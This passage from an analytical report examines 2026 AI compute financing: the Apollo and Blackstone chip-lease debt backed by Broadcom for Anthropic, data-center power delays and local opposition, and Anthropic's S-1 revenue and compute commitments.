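The debt shrank by $1 billion, from $35.5 billion to $34.5 billion, with the entire reduction coming from the A2 notes. The press rounded these figures to $36 billion and $35 billion.

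Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, mentioned the deal on an earnings call in the first week of June, and the companies announced it on June 9 as the first transaction of a much larger program, the AI XPV Platform. In a joint release published by Apollo (2026), they said the platform was designed to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. All of it would use Broadcom's custom AI chips and networking equipment. Apollo and Blackstone are the platform's first anchor investors, but the $35 billion covers only about the first gigawatt, and the release named no lenders for the rest.

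### From the lenders to the racks and back

Apollo's structured-finance unit, Atlas SP Partners, set up the SPV. The project was called "Big Sky" internally, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. Atlas also put in $0.8 billion of equity, which in effect makes it the SPV's owner, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, citing Bloomberg.

Broadcom arranged for Apollo to take on existing agreements to buy the racks (cabinets of TPUs and networking equipment), along with their leases. The SPV therefore had Anthropic as a tenant, committed to paying rent, before the lenders paid for any hardware.

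The racks go into data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Fluidstack, the neocloud that TeraWulf is building for in New York, supplies the space and runs the sites. Anthropic therefore pays the SPV for the racks and Fluidstack for somewhere to run them. The buildings have their own lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified five projects and measured their capacity by the power available to the computers themselves.

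| Site | Developer | Capacity (MW) | Debt ($bn) | Debt per MW ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of a data-center shell at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, so lenders appear to be paying for most of the construction. Google supports Fluidstack's rent at these sites, on terms that vary by project. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. The initial term is twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the racks, so the building will need at least one more generation of chips before that term ends.

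The two kinds of debt total nearly $50 billion for at most 1.43 gigawatts, or at least $35 billion per gigawatt. That falls between Cleary Gottlieb's estimates and Van Nieuwerburgh's. The full cost is higher because the developers and Atlas also put in equity.

The SPV receives the $34.5 billion in installments. Epoch AI reported that the lenders would release the money as the racks arrived, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and would have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Apollo (2026) described a "multi-year draw schedule" in its June 9 release. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the Substack newsletter capefearadvisors, described the borrowing as a single upfront payment, which conflicts with Apollo's account.

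Lending in stages limits the lenders' losses if Anthropic fails early. If Anthropic collapsed when the SPV had received only $10 billion of racks, the lenders would have about $10 billion at risk, with the racks as collateral. The SPV also avoids paying full interest on money it can't use yet. In return, the lenders are committed for a long time. An insurer that agreed in June 2026 to lend at 5.75% still has to do so in 2027, even if investors are nervous about AI by then and similar debt pays 7%.

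A late building is a harder problem, because the racks are useless without power and Fluidstack's sites depend on grid connections and construction schedules that the chip lenders do not control. If Broadcom can delay deliveries, the SPV draws the money later, but racks that have already arrived lose value while they sit unused.

### Who bought the debt, and why insurers wanted it

Banks bought the A1 notes. Wells Fargo coordinated the sale with BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS. Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley placed the A2 notes with institutional investors, including Athene, Apollo's insurance company. Other investors took about half of the total debt.

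Several of these firms had more than one role. Morgan Stanley was Broadcom's lead adviser as well as a seller of the A2 notes, and Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Citi advised Apollo. Apollo arranged the financing, owns the SPV through Atlas and lends to it through Athene. Blackstone already held about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Next Web. As a lender, it wants Anthropic to be careful with money, but its shareholding may lead it to prefer more risk.

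Athene sells annuities. Customers give it savings now in return for payments later, and it keeps the difference between what it earns and what it has promised. Suppose it has promised customers 4.5% a year on $1 billion. It would lose $5 million a year if it bought Treasury bonds paying 4%, but make $12.5 million a year before expenses if it bought A2 notes paying 5.75%. Athene is also unlikely to have to sell in a hurry, as Slok argued of insurers in general.

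Regulators also let insurers hold less capital against safer debt. Both senior tranches received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, according to 董's article. Private ratings go to the investors in a deal, not to the public. These ratings depended mainly on Broadcom's credit.

The yield and the rating were probably more important to insurers than the length of the loan. Private Equity Wire gave the usual explanation for their demand, which is that insurers want long-term assets to match their long-term obligations. That fits the long-dated Hyperion bonds much better than a loan on five-year leases. If the SPV repaid its debt in equal yearly payments, the average dollar would come back after about three years, and Athene would have to reinvest it.

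Apollo and Blackstone kept large parts of the debt, which shows some confidence in the deal. But this is weaker evidence about Anthropic than it seems, because anyone who holds the senior notes is exposed mainly to Broadcom. The equity would take the first losses if Anthropic failed, but it is only $0.8 billion, or 2.3% of what the SPV raised.

### What the debt costs

The A2 and B notes have fixed rates of 5.75% and 8.5%. The A1 notes pay 100 basis points more than Treasuries. If Treasuries yielded 4%, the SPV would pay about $2.1 billion a year in interest on the full debt.

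| Tranche | Size ($bn) | Rate | Interest per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 5.0% | 0.30 |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | 1.38 |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | 0.38 |
| Total | 34.5 | 6.0% | 2.06 |

The blended rate of 6% hardly depends on the Treasury yield, because the A1 notes are a small part of the debt. The rate is 5.9% if Treasuries yield 3.5% and 6.1% if they yield 4.5%.

Press accounts differ on the price of the B notes. Bloomberg reported that they sold at face value. According to 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, the *Financial Times* reported 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. At that price, the SPV would have received $45 million to $90 million less, and buyers would earn close to 9%. The blended cost would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

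Anthropic's rent has to cover much more than interest. If the SPV repaid the full $34.5 billion at 6% in five equal yearly payments, it would need about $8.2 billion a year. The rent could be somewhat lower because the lenders are also relying on the chips to have some value at the end. For example, if they counted on $5 billion from selling or re-leasing the old chips, rent of $7.3 billion a year would be enough.

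Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, so rent of $8.2 billion would have taken about 90% of it. By May 2026 annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same rent was about 17% of it. If revenue held up, a lease that Anthropic could barely have paid at the end of 2025 would now be a large but ordinary expense.

Borrowing through the SPV at about 6% let Anthropic keep its cash for other uses, including much larger computing contracts, without selling more shares. It could probably have bought many of the chips with its own money, since it had raised $65 billion from investors in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

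### How much of it Anthropic has to record

The Next Web wrote that the loan "does not sit on Anthropic's balance sheet". That is true of the SPV's notes if Anthropic doesn't control the SPV, but Anthropic still has to record the present value of its rent as the racks arrive.

In this deal the two amounts are nearly the same. Five yearly payments of $8.2 billion, discounted at the B notes' 8.5%, are worth about $32 billion. Anthropic would never record that much at once, because the racks arrive in stages and it pays rent on the early ones before the last are delivered, but most of the borrowing should show up as a lease liability. Much more of the borrowing does not show up this way at Hyperion, where the first lease is far shorter than the debt.

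### What Broadcom promised

The most reliable account of the backstop is in Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on May 3. Broadcom signed the agreement on June 8, too late to include it in the quarter's accounts, so it described the deal in Note 11, which covers later events. The note refers only to "an investor partner" and "a customer". Item 5 of Part II repeats the text but names the partner as Apollo. Neither passage names Anthropic, but the joint release the next day did.

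Broadcom backs the customer's lease obligations over five-year terms. The backstop grows as the racks are installed and shrinks as the customer pays its rent. Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, either of which would reduce its exposure.

Press reports differed on what Broadcom had promised. Bloomberg reported that Broadcom had signed a "residual value support" agreement on the senior debt, which was $31 billion when Apollo and Blackstone marketed the deal and $30 billion when they closed it. Under the agreement, if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the SPV owed, Broadcom would cover the whole shortfall for holders of the A1 and A2 notes. The Paypers, following the *Financial Times*, wrote that Broadcom would cover missed interest.

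These accounts can all be right. The SPV repays the senior notes out of Anthropic's rent, so a promise to cover the rent protects both interest and principal. The $30 billion is the face value of the notes Broadcom supports, while the $29 billion is the most Broadcom could have to pay at any one time.

The maximum is probably lower than the face value because the SPV borrows in stages. If Anthropic pays off at least $1 billion of the senior debt before the SPV draws the last of it, the balance never reaches $30 billion. Even if it did, the cap would matter only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion.

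The $29 billion is also a gross figure. As capefearadvisors noted, accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could pay, without subtracting what it might recover from the collateral. Broadcom would lose that much only if Anthropic defaulted near the peak and no one else wanted to use or buy the racks.

"Residual value" is a slightly misleading name here, because the supplier pays if the tenant defaults, whereas at Hyperion the tenant itself may have to pay when it leaves. Morgan Stanley arranged both deals.

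Broadcom could make a payment of this size, but it would hurt. The company had $19.6 billion of cash on May 3 and generated $10.5 billion from operations in the previous three months. At that rate, it would generate $29 billion in about eight months. It also had $66.7 billion of debt and was spending heavily on dividends and share repurchases, though it could cut those payouts in an emergency.

### If Anthropic stopped paying

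Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV still owes $20 billion on the A1 and A2 notes and the full $4.5 billion on the B notes. The SPV sells the racks for $8 billion, and all of that goes to the senior holders. Broadcom pays them the other $12 billion. The B holders get nothing from the sale, and Atlas loses its equity.

The outcome depends on what the chips are worth at that point:

| Racks sell for ($bn) | Senior holders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | B holders get | B holders lose |
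|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 26 | 20 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The senior holders recover all their money in every row. Broadcom bears the loss when the price is below $20 billion, and the B holders lose money at any price below $24.5 billion. In the last row, $1.5 billion is left for Atlas.

The B holders would do much better if Broadcom took over the lease. A company that takes over a lease normally has to pay the full rent, which would repay both the B notes and the senior notes. In this example, the remaining rent would be worth about $24.5 billion in today's money. Selling the racks costs Broadcom $12 billion, so taking over the lease is cheaper only if Broadcom can rent the racks to someone else for more than $12.5 billion over the remaining term.

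A buyer who thought the racks could earn that much would normally pay more than $8 billion for them. But a forced sale of so many specialized machines might well fetch a poor price, particularly if other AI companies were struggling too. Broadcom has a reason to avoid flooding the market with cheap used TPUs, because they would compete with its new ones. Broadcom could therefore rescue the B holders, though it has promised them nothing.

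The SPV can sell the chips only after Anthropic has missed its payments for a certain period, and the racks keep aging during that period and the search for a buyer. The delay is mostly an inconvenience for the senior holders, but each month could be expensive for Broadcom and the B holders.

### Why lenders accepted the deal

The rent gives lenders a fixed schedule of payments, which Anthropic owes even if demand for Claude falls and it uses the chips less, unless it goes bankrupt. A five-year term is also within most estimates of how long AI chips stay useful. The lenders depend much less on a renewal than lenders to a building whose tenant has signed for four years.

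Broadcom's backstop made the debt cheaper. Investors wanted 8.5% for the B notes and 5.75% for the A2 notes, a difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treated this difference as an upper limit on what the backstop was worth to investors, because the A2 holders are also repaid first.

However, the estimate may understate what Anthropic gained. Apollo and Blackstone had to find buyers for only $4.5 billion of unguaranteed debt. To sell $34.5 billion of it, they might have had to offer more than 8.5%, or they might not have been able to sell that much.

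The price of the B notes is the best evidence of what investors thought of Anthropic itself. The notes pay 4.5 percentage points more than Treasuries, which yield 4%. If a default would wipe out the notes, they still return more on average than Treasuries as long as the chance of default is below about 4% a year. Aldasoro and colleagues found an average spread of 6.2 points on private loans to AI companies, though they measured it against a different benchmark. Investors therefore seem to have considered Anthropic's junior debt safer than a typical AI loan.

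The financing was also helped by a shortage of computing power. AI labs could not get all they wanted in mid-2026, so lenders could hope to find another user for the racks. Apollo partner Jamshid Ehsani called AI computing "one of the most compelling new asset classes in finance", citing its contracted income and growing shortage. He was selling the product, but the shortage was real. It is unclear how long it will last, which matters because resale prices depend on demand several years ahead.

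Epoch AI concluded more broadly that a lack of financing was unlikely to limit the growth of AI computing in the near term. Investors had provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI thought this was a good test of investors' willingness to lend against future growth because much of the financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

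That description fits some of the loans for buildings, but the chip deal makes up about 70% of the total. Apollo and Blackstone marketed it in late May, when Anthropic's revenue was more than five times as high and it had just raised $65 billion. Even then, investors lent only $4.5 billion without support from Broadcom. The deal shows that investors would lend very large sums when a strong guarantor backed a fast-growing lab, but it is much weaker evidence about a lab with slower growth or no guarantor.

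### What could go wrong

The Next Web objected that a chipmaker was, "in effect, underwriting the demand for its own chips". Broadcom earns money when the SPV buys the racks, and would pay some of it back only if Anthropic defaulted. This could tempt Broadcom to support sales to a customer that no independent lender would finance on the same terms. In its quarterly report, Broadcom warned that backstops could add to its fixed obligations and weaken its finances.

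The guarantee is also worth less than Broadcom's current rating suggests, because Broadcom could weaken at the same time as Anthropic. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would probably be losing sales to other AI customers too. Its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue.

Broadcom could manage this problem for a single deal because it also has a large software business, which had $5.6 billion of operating income in the quarter, before some shared costs. At that rate, software income alone could cover the $12 billion payment in the example above within about seven months.

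But Broadcom and its partners want to repeat the deal many times. The first one provided $34.5 billion of debt for between 1 and 1.43 gigawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt, the platform's target of 20 gigawatts would need roughly $480 billion to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share, its maximum exposure would be more than $400 billion, over twice its total assets. Its exposure to the early deals would have shrunk by the time of the later ones, which would help a little. But the platform can reach its target only if lenders accept much more debt without Broadcom's backing or other companies provide guarantees too.

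Epoch AI expected lenders to become more comfortable as rent came in and the first deals performed. That is plausible, but the good record would come from years in which AI was growing quickly, so lenders could learn little from it about how these deals would fare in a slump. Broadcom has since taken on more risk with Anthropic. In October, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that Anthropic had warned in its stock-market prospectus of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier.

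All of the rent comes from one tenant, Anthropic. In an April filing about its wider agreement to supply Anthropic with TPU capacity, Broadcom acknowledged that the use of that capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". The five Fluidstack sites also depend on Anthropic, so if it failed, Broadcom would need a new user for the racks at the same time as Fluidstack needed a new customer for the buildings. One buyer could take both, but a buyer that wanted only the racks would need more than a gigawatt of power somewhere else.

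Finding a buyer for the TPUs could be hard because they work best with software written for them, and most AI companies have built theirs around Nvidia's chips. Google is the obvious buyer, as it already uses TPUs on a huge scale, but without another obvious buyer, the seller would be in a poor position to bargain. Google would also have its own obligations at the Fluidstack sites to deal with.

Finally, the chips could lose value faster than the SPV repays its debt. After two years of equal payments it would still owe about $21.9 billion, so the racks would have to be worth 62% of what they cost to cover the debt. That is a high price for two-year-old chips if newer ones do the same work for much less. The B notes and the equity would absorb losses first, but together they make up only 15% of the SPV's funding, which is little protection when equipment ages this quickly. Without Broadcom,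 the senior notes would have been a much riskier investment.

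## Power shortages and local opposition, June to December 2026

The racks in the Anthropic deal generate no revenue until a data center can power them. Moody's had warned since 2024 that electricity might be delayed, and in 2026 it often was. Even so, the US was on course to add more data-center capacity than in 2025. Many of the failed projects were also too early in development to have much debt.

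### How much capacity came online

Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, made the best-known forecast of delays. In late February it predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would be late. Developers had promised at least 16 gigawatts across roughly 140 projects but were building only about 5. The other 11 gigawatts had been announced but not started, and a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late.

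Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (May 2026) looked at a longer period and found that about 72% of US data centers due to open within a year had opened on time. The bank expected that share to fall to about 60% for the following year and 50% for the following two years. It blamed shortages of labor and equipment for most delays.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis objected in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that Sightline had taken developers' announcements at face value. Two hyperscalers alone were building more than the 5 gigawatts Sightline had counted. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its 2026 forecast by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

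The satellite-data company SynMax took a middle position in *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026).

| Forecast | New capacity in 2026 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 8–11 GW on time, of 16 GW announced | World |
| Goldman Sachs | 13.6 GW | US |
| SynMax | 14–16 GW | US |
| SemiAnalysis, as cited by SynMax | 21 GW | US |

Sightline almost certainly missed many projects. It counted nearly 6 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 gigawatts in the US alone. Goldman's forecast may be too high, because developers opened only 2.2 gigawatts in the first quarter and would have to build about 75% faster for the rest of the year to meet it. The bank said it had allowed for delays, but its forecast is almost the same as the developers' schedule.

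Projects already started should matter most to lenders, because developers borrow heavily once work begins. SynMax found that these projects were mostly on schedule and the delays came earlier, before anyone had cleared the land. SynMax and SemiAnalysis both sell construction data, so they have a reason to criticize cheaper estimates, but they agree on this point even though they disagree about the total.

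### How long the grid takes, and which projects slipped

Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, estimated that a data center takes 1 to 3 years to build and the grid infrastructure it needs takes 5 to 15. Cappers estimated 3 to 11 years for the grid infrastructure. These are general estimates, not measurements of waits in 2026, and a site that can use existing lines may get power much sooner.

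Speculative requests to connect to the grid can delay developers who already have a tenant and a loan, because engineers have to study those requests too. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large customers, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought 311 gigawatts of this was for data centers that nobody would build.

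The regulatory data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that authorities had blocked, in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, relayed that count from the *Financial Times*, along with an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of planned US capacity was credible. The causes differed widely:

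| Project | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Loughton, UK | Microsoft withdrew as main tenant | No grid power expected until the 2030s |
| Oracle's Project Jupiter, New Mexico | SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029, about two years late | Gas pipeline and permits |
| Core Scientific, Texas | Missed its target of 250 MW for CoreWeave by the end of 2025 | Permits, redesign, weather |
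| Nebius, New Jersey | About 25 MW running in December 2025, of 100 MW promised | Late equipment and slow installation |

Power caused the two most serious problems. The Texas and New Jersey sites had ordinary construction delays, and the builder of the Nebius site still worked faster than the industry average. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft was unchanged and that it was considering other power sources.

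### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a planned campus of four buildings near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, where Oracle will run computers for OpenAI. The developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion. The campus will need about 2.45 gigawatts, which it is supposed to generate on site from natural gas.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the early history from regulatory filings. The developers first applied to build two gas-turbine plants, each limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one of the plants could emit 521 tons. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons, but these also need gas, and the site had no pipeline.

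| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | A contract sets August 15, 2026 as the pipeline's opening date |
| March 20, 2026 | The state land office refuses to let the pipeline cross its land |
| April 27 | Oracle drops the turbines in favor of fuel cells |
| May 15 | Federal regulators open a full review of the pipeline |
| June 10 | Oracle tells investors to expect the first capacity in the first half of 2027 |
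| July 15 | The land commissioner refuses the route again |
| August 14 | The pipeline company moves the opening to February 1, 2027 |
| September 24 | Bloomberg reports that Oracle has sent the developer a force majeure notice |
| October 19 | Work on the power plant has still not begun |

The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, objected to the project's emissions and water use (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). By October the plant was also waiting for an air-quality permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

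Oracle has considered trucking in the gas, which costs about four times as much as piping it. It has supplied a site near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). The New Mexico pipeline would carry up to 400,000 million British thermal units (BTU) a day. If pipeline gas cost $3 per million BTU, trucking that much would add about $3.6 million a day, or $1.3 billion a year. Trucking is therefore more realistic for starting the first building than for running the whole campus.

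### Who pays when the power is late

Under an ordinary lease, the landlord bears the cost of a delay, and the lender bears it only if the landlord runs out of money. Two large contracts divide that cost in opposite ways.

Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a major site in West Virginia is delayed, according to Parekh. That protects Anthropic, but Nscale could lose a customer as well as several months of income. Nscale's lenders would then depend on it finding another customer. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts.

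Oracle appears to have accepted much more of the risk in New Mexico. *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Oracle cannot end the lease and must pay rent whether or not the site has power. Landlords like such terms because they can borrow against the rent without the lender having to rely on a pipeline.

The force majeure notice made this protection look less certain. A force majeure clause excuses one side from its obligations because of events it cannot control. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Oracle wanted the right to postpone payments if the campus missed its 2028 target date. Oracle was not trying to leave the project, which it said was on schedule. Blue Owl, whose subsidiary received the notice, replied that the notice did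 not change anyone's financial commitments.

If Blue Owl is right, Oracle will pay rent on buildings it can't use, while OpenAI presumably pays nothing for computing it has not received. If Oracle is right, the landlord has to cover the interest on its $18 billion construction loan. At 6.5% (the loan's spread of 2.5 percentage points plus an assumed benchmark rate of 4%), the interest is about $98 million a month once the landlord has borrowed the full amount. A six-month delay would cost $585 million, and a year nearly $1.2 billion.

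The loan also lasts only four years. If the site gets its first power in 2029, as SemiAnalysis expects, the landlord will have little time to show that the site works before needing a new loan. A bank could reasonably extend the old loan if Oracle was still paying rent, but would find that harder to justify otherwise.

Lenders that avoided the power risk by relying on Oracle's rent took on more of Oracle's credit risk, because even an unconditional lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay. S&P rates Oracle one step above junk, and Oracle spent $5 billion more than it took in during the quarter before the notice.

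### Moratoriums, taxes and utility terms

In 2026, at least 14 states had considered or were still considering a moratorium, a temporary freeze on permits for new data centers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Moody's cited in a report covered by Connect CRE. More than 1,000 US communities tried to introduce a moratorium or other restrictions that year, according to *Financial Times* research cited by Parekh.

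Early moratoriums had little effect on construction. At least four Indiana counties had passed one by April, but none of them had any data centers. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, which the governor vetoed that month. Developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data centers there. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that opposition often kills speculative projects but rarely delays one that has money and equipment, though they counted Jupiter as an exception.

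On November 3, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They favored restrictions in all but one of these votes. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them altogether. In one Wisconsin community, any development costing more than $450 million will now need voters' approval.

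State results may matter more. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Data Center Watch counted 34 winning candidates for governor, of whom 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, had called for a pause in construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

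Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The commission helps decide what data centers pay for electricity, so it can affect them even without a moratorium.

The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the results had put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). SynMax had seen land cleared for 35 gigawatts of projects since April 2025, so most of the 191 gigawatts must be at an early stage, when lenders have little money at stake. Utilities could still lose money if they build power plants for data centers that never open.

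Most of the new governors take office in January 2027, and some will need their legislatures' help to keep their promises. Changes to tax breaks could come sooner than bans. Wisconsin's governor-elect wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers. Texas may lose about $3.3 billion from its exemption. The state's sales tax is 6.25%, so without the exemption a buyer would pay $62.5 million more for every $1 billion of servers. Tenants usually buy the servers, so they would pay most of this tax.

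Other states are competing for the projects. Moody's expected restrictions to push developers toward more welcoming places and noted that Michigan and West Virginia had recently added incentives. Moving a project does not help a lender whose loan is secured by land in the original state.

Utility terms also became stricter. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to prove they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept supply cuts when power is short. Speculative connection requests slowed after the law took effect. In April, governors from both parties asked PJM, the largest US grid operator, to protect households from data centers' costs. Some regulators now refuse to connect projects that do not supply their own power, according to Parekh.

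An industry speaker said in S&P Global (2026) that data centers were willing to post credit if regulators required it. Posting credit protects the utility, but it can leave the landlord's lenders less protected, because cash set aside for the utility can't be used to pay interest during a delay.

### Ways around the shortage

Developers are increasingly generating power on site. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported in February that delays had already pushed some hyperscalers to do so. Oracle's site near Salt Lake City shows that on-site generation can work even without a pipeline, but Jupiter's developers still needed gas, an air permit and permission to cross public land. Lenders have to check each of these as carefully as a grid connection.

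Another option is flexible demand, where a data center agrees to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. The utility can then connect it without adding capacity to supply it during the few busiest hours of the year. The data center may lose little computing, since halving its electricity use for 100 hours a year would reduce its annual computing by about 0.6%. Martucci (2026) found in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers were embracing flexibility and alternative technologies they had once considered too unwieldy.

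Scarce power also makes finished sites more valuable. The property firm CBRE reported that only 1.4% of the space in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Those markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity, so only about 150 megawatts was available, less than the smallest of Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites provides. If a tenant left a working data center in one of these markets, the landlord could probably find a new tenant quickly. A moratorium would help the landlord by keeping out competitors.

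This is good evidence that lenders to finished data centers were well protected in 2026, but much weaker evidence that lenders to sites without power were. Most of CBRE's markets are also established ones, where tenants are easier to find than in the New Mexico desert.

### How power shortages could cause several defaults at once

Data-center loans can default together when they depend on the same tenant. S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026) argued in July that defaults are also becoming more correlated because operators depend on the same power supplies, equipment makers and permit rules. One regional power shortage or change in regulation could hurt several operators at once.

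If ten data centers are waiting for power from the same utility, their bank may have to extend all ten loans at once. The landlords would also be looking for new lenders at the same time, and each would struggle to explain why its site was a better risk than the others.

S&P Global did not estimate how strong the correlation was, and its post promotes the company's credit-analysis products. But the mechanism is plausible, and spreading loans across regions may not solve the problem. In May, Goldman Sachs expected power shortages to be worst in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest, and thought Texas and Georgia had enough new power plants on the way. A lender that shifted its lending to Texas and Georgia for that reason would have chosen two of the states where the November elections increased political risk most.

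A lender with loans to both new and finished data centers has some protection, however, because the power shortage that delays the new sites makes the loans to finished ones safer. It would lose that protection if demand for computing fell, because rents could then drop at the finished sites while the new ones were still waiting for power.

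## Demand for computing and the labs' ability to pay, June to December 2026

Weak demand, the second risk Moody's named, would hurt most lenders only if it left a tenant unable to pay. Anthropic is the obvious tenant to examine because its rent repays the $34.5 billion chip loan of June, and its accounts became public on October 26, 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. The filing included results only through June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter.

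### Fast growth and a small operating loss

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss ($bn) |
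|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | | -1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | 1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | -0.6 |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) traced most of that to an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic's convertible notes, which can turn into shares, had become more valuable as the company's value rose.

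Growth probably slowed within the quarter too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) relayed a report that annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue times four is $68 billion. If both figures are right, revenue grew by roughly 6–10% a month in August and September, compared with nearly 14% a month from the second quarter to the third. Even 6% a month would double revenue in a year.

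Anthropic's rent on the June chips, an estimated $8.2 billion a year, would take about 12% of its revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic could pay that even if its revenue halved, but it has also promised a great deal of money to other suppliers.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion on November 2 and at $900.9 billion eight days later. Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure. Some of it is rent on equipment and buildings that Anthropic hasn't received yet, like the leases Moody's counted at the hyperscalers. Much of the rest is minimum spending on cloud services. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the computing.

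Anthropic's minimum commitments are $121.3 billion to Google, about $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If a data center is late, Anthropic therefore spends less for a while, and the supplier bears the cost of the delay.

The contracts run until 2045, but about half the money is due by the end of 2030. The totals below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

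| Period | Commitments ($bn) | Average per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 71 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 381 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449 | 30 |

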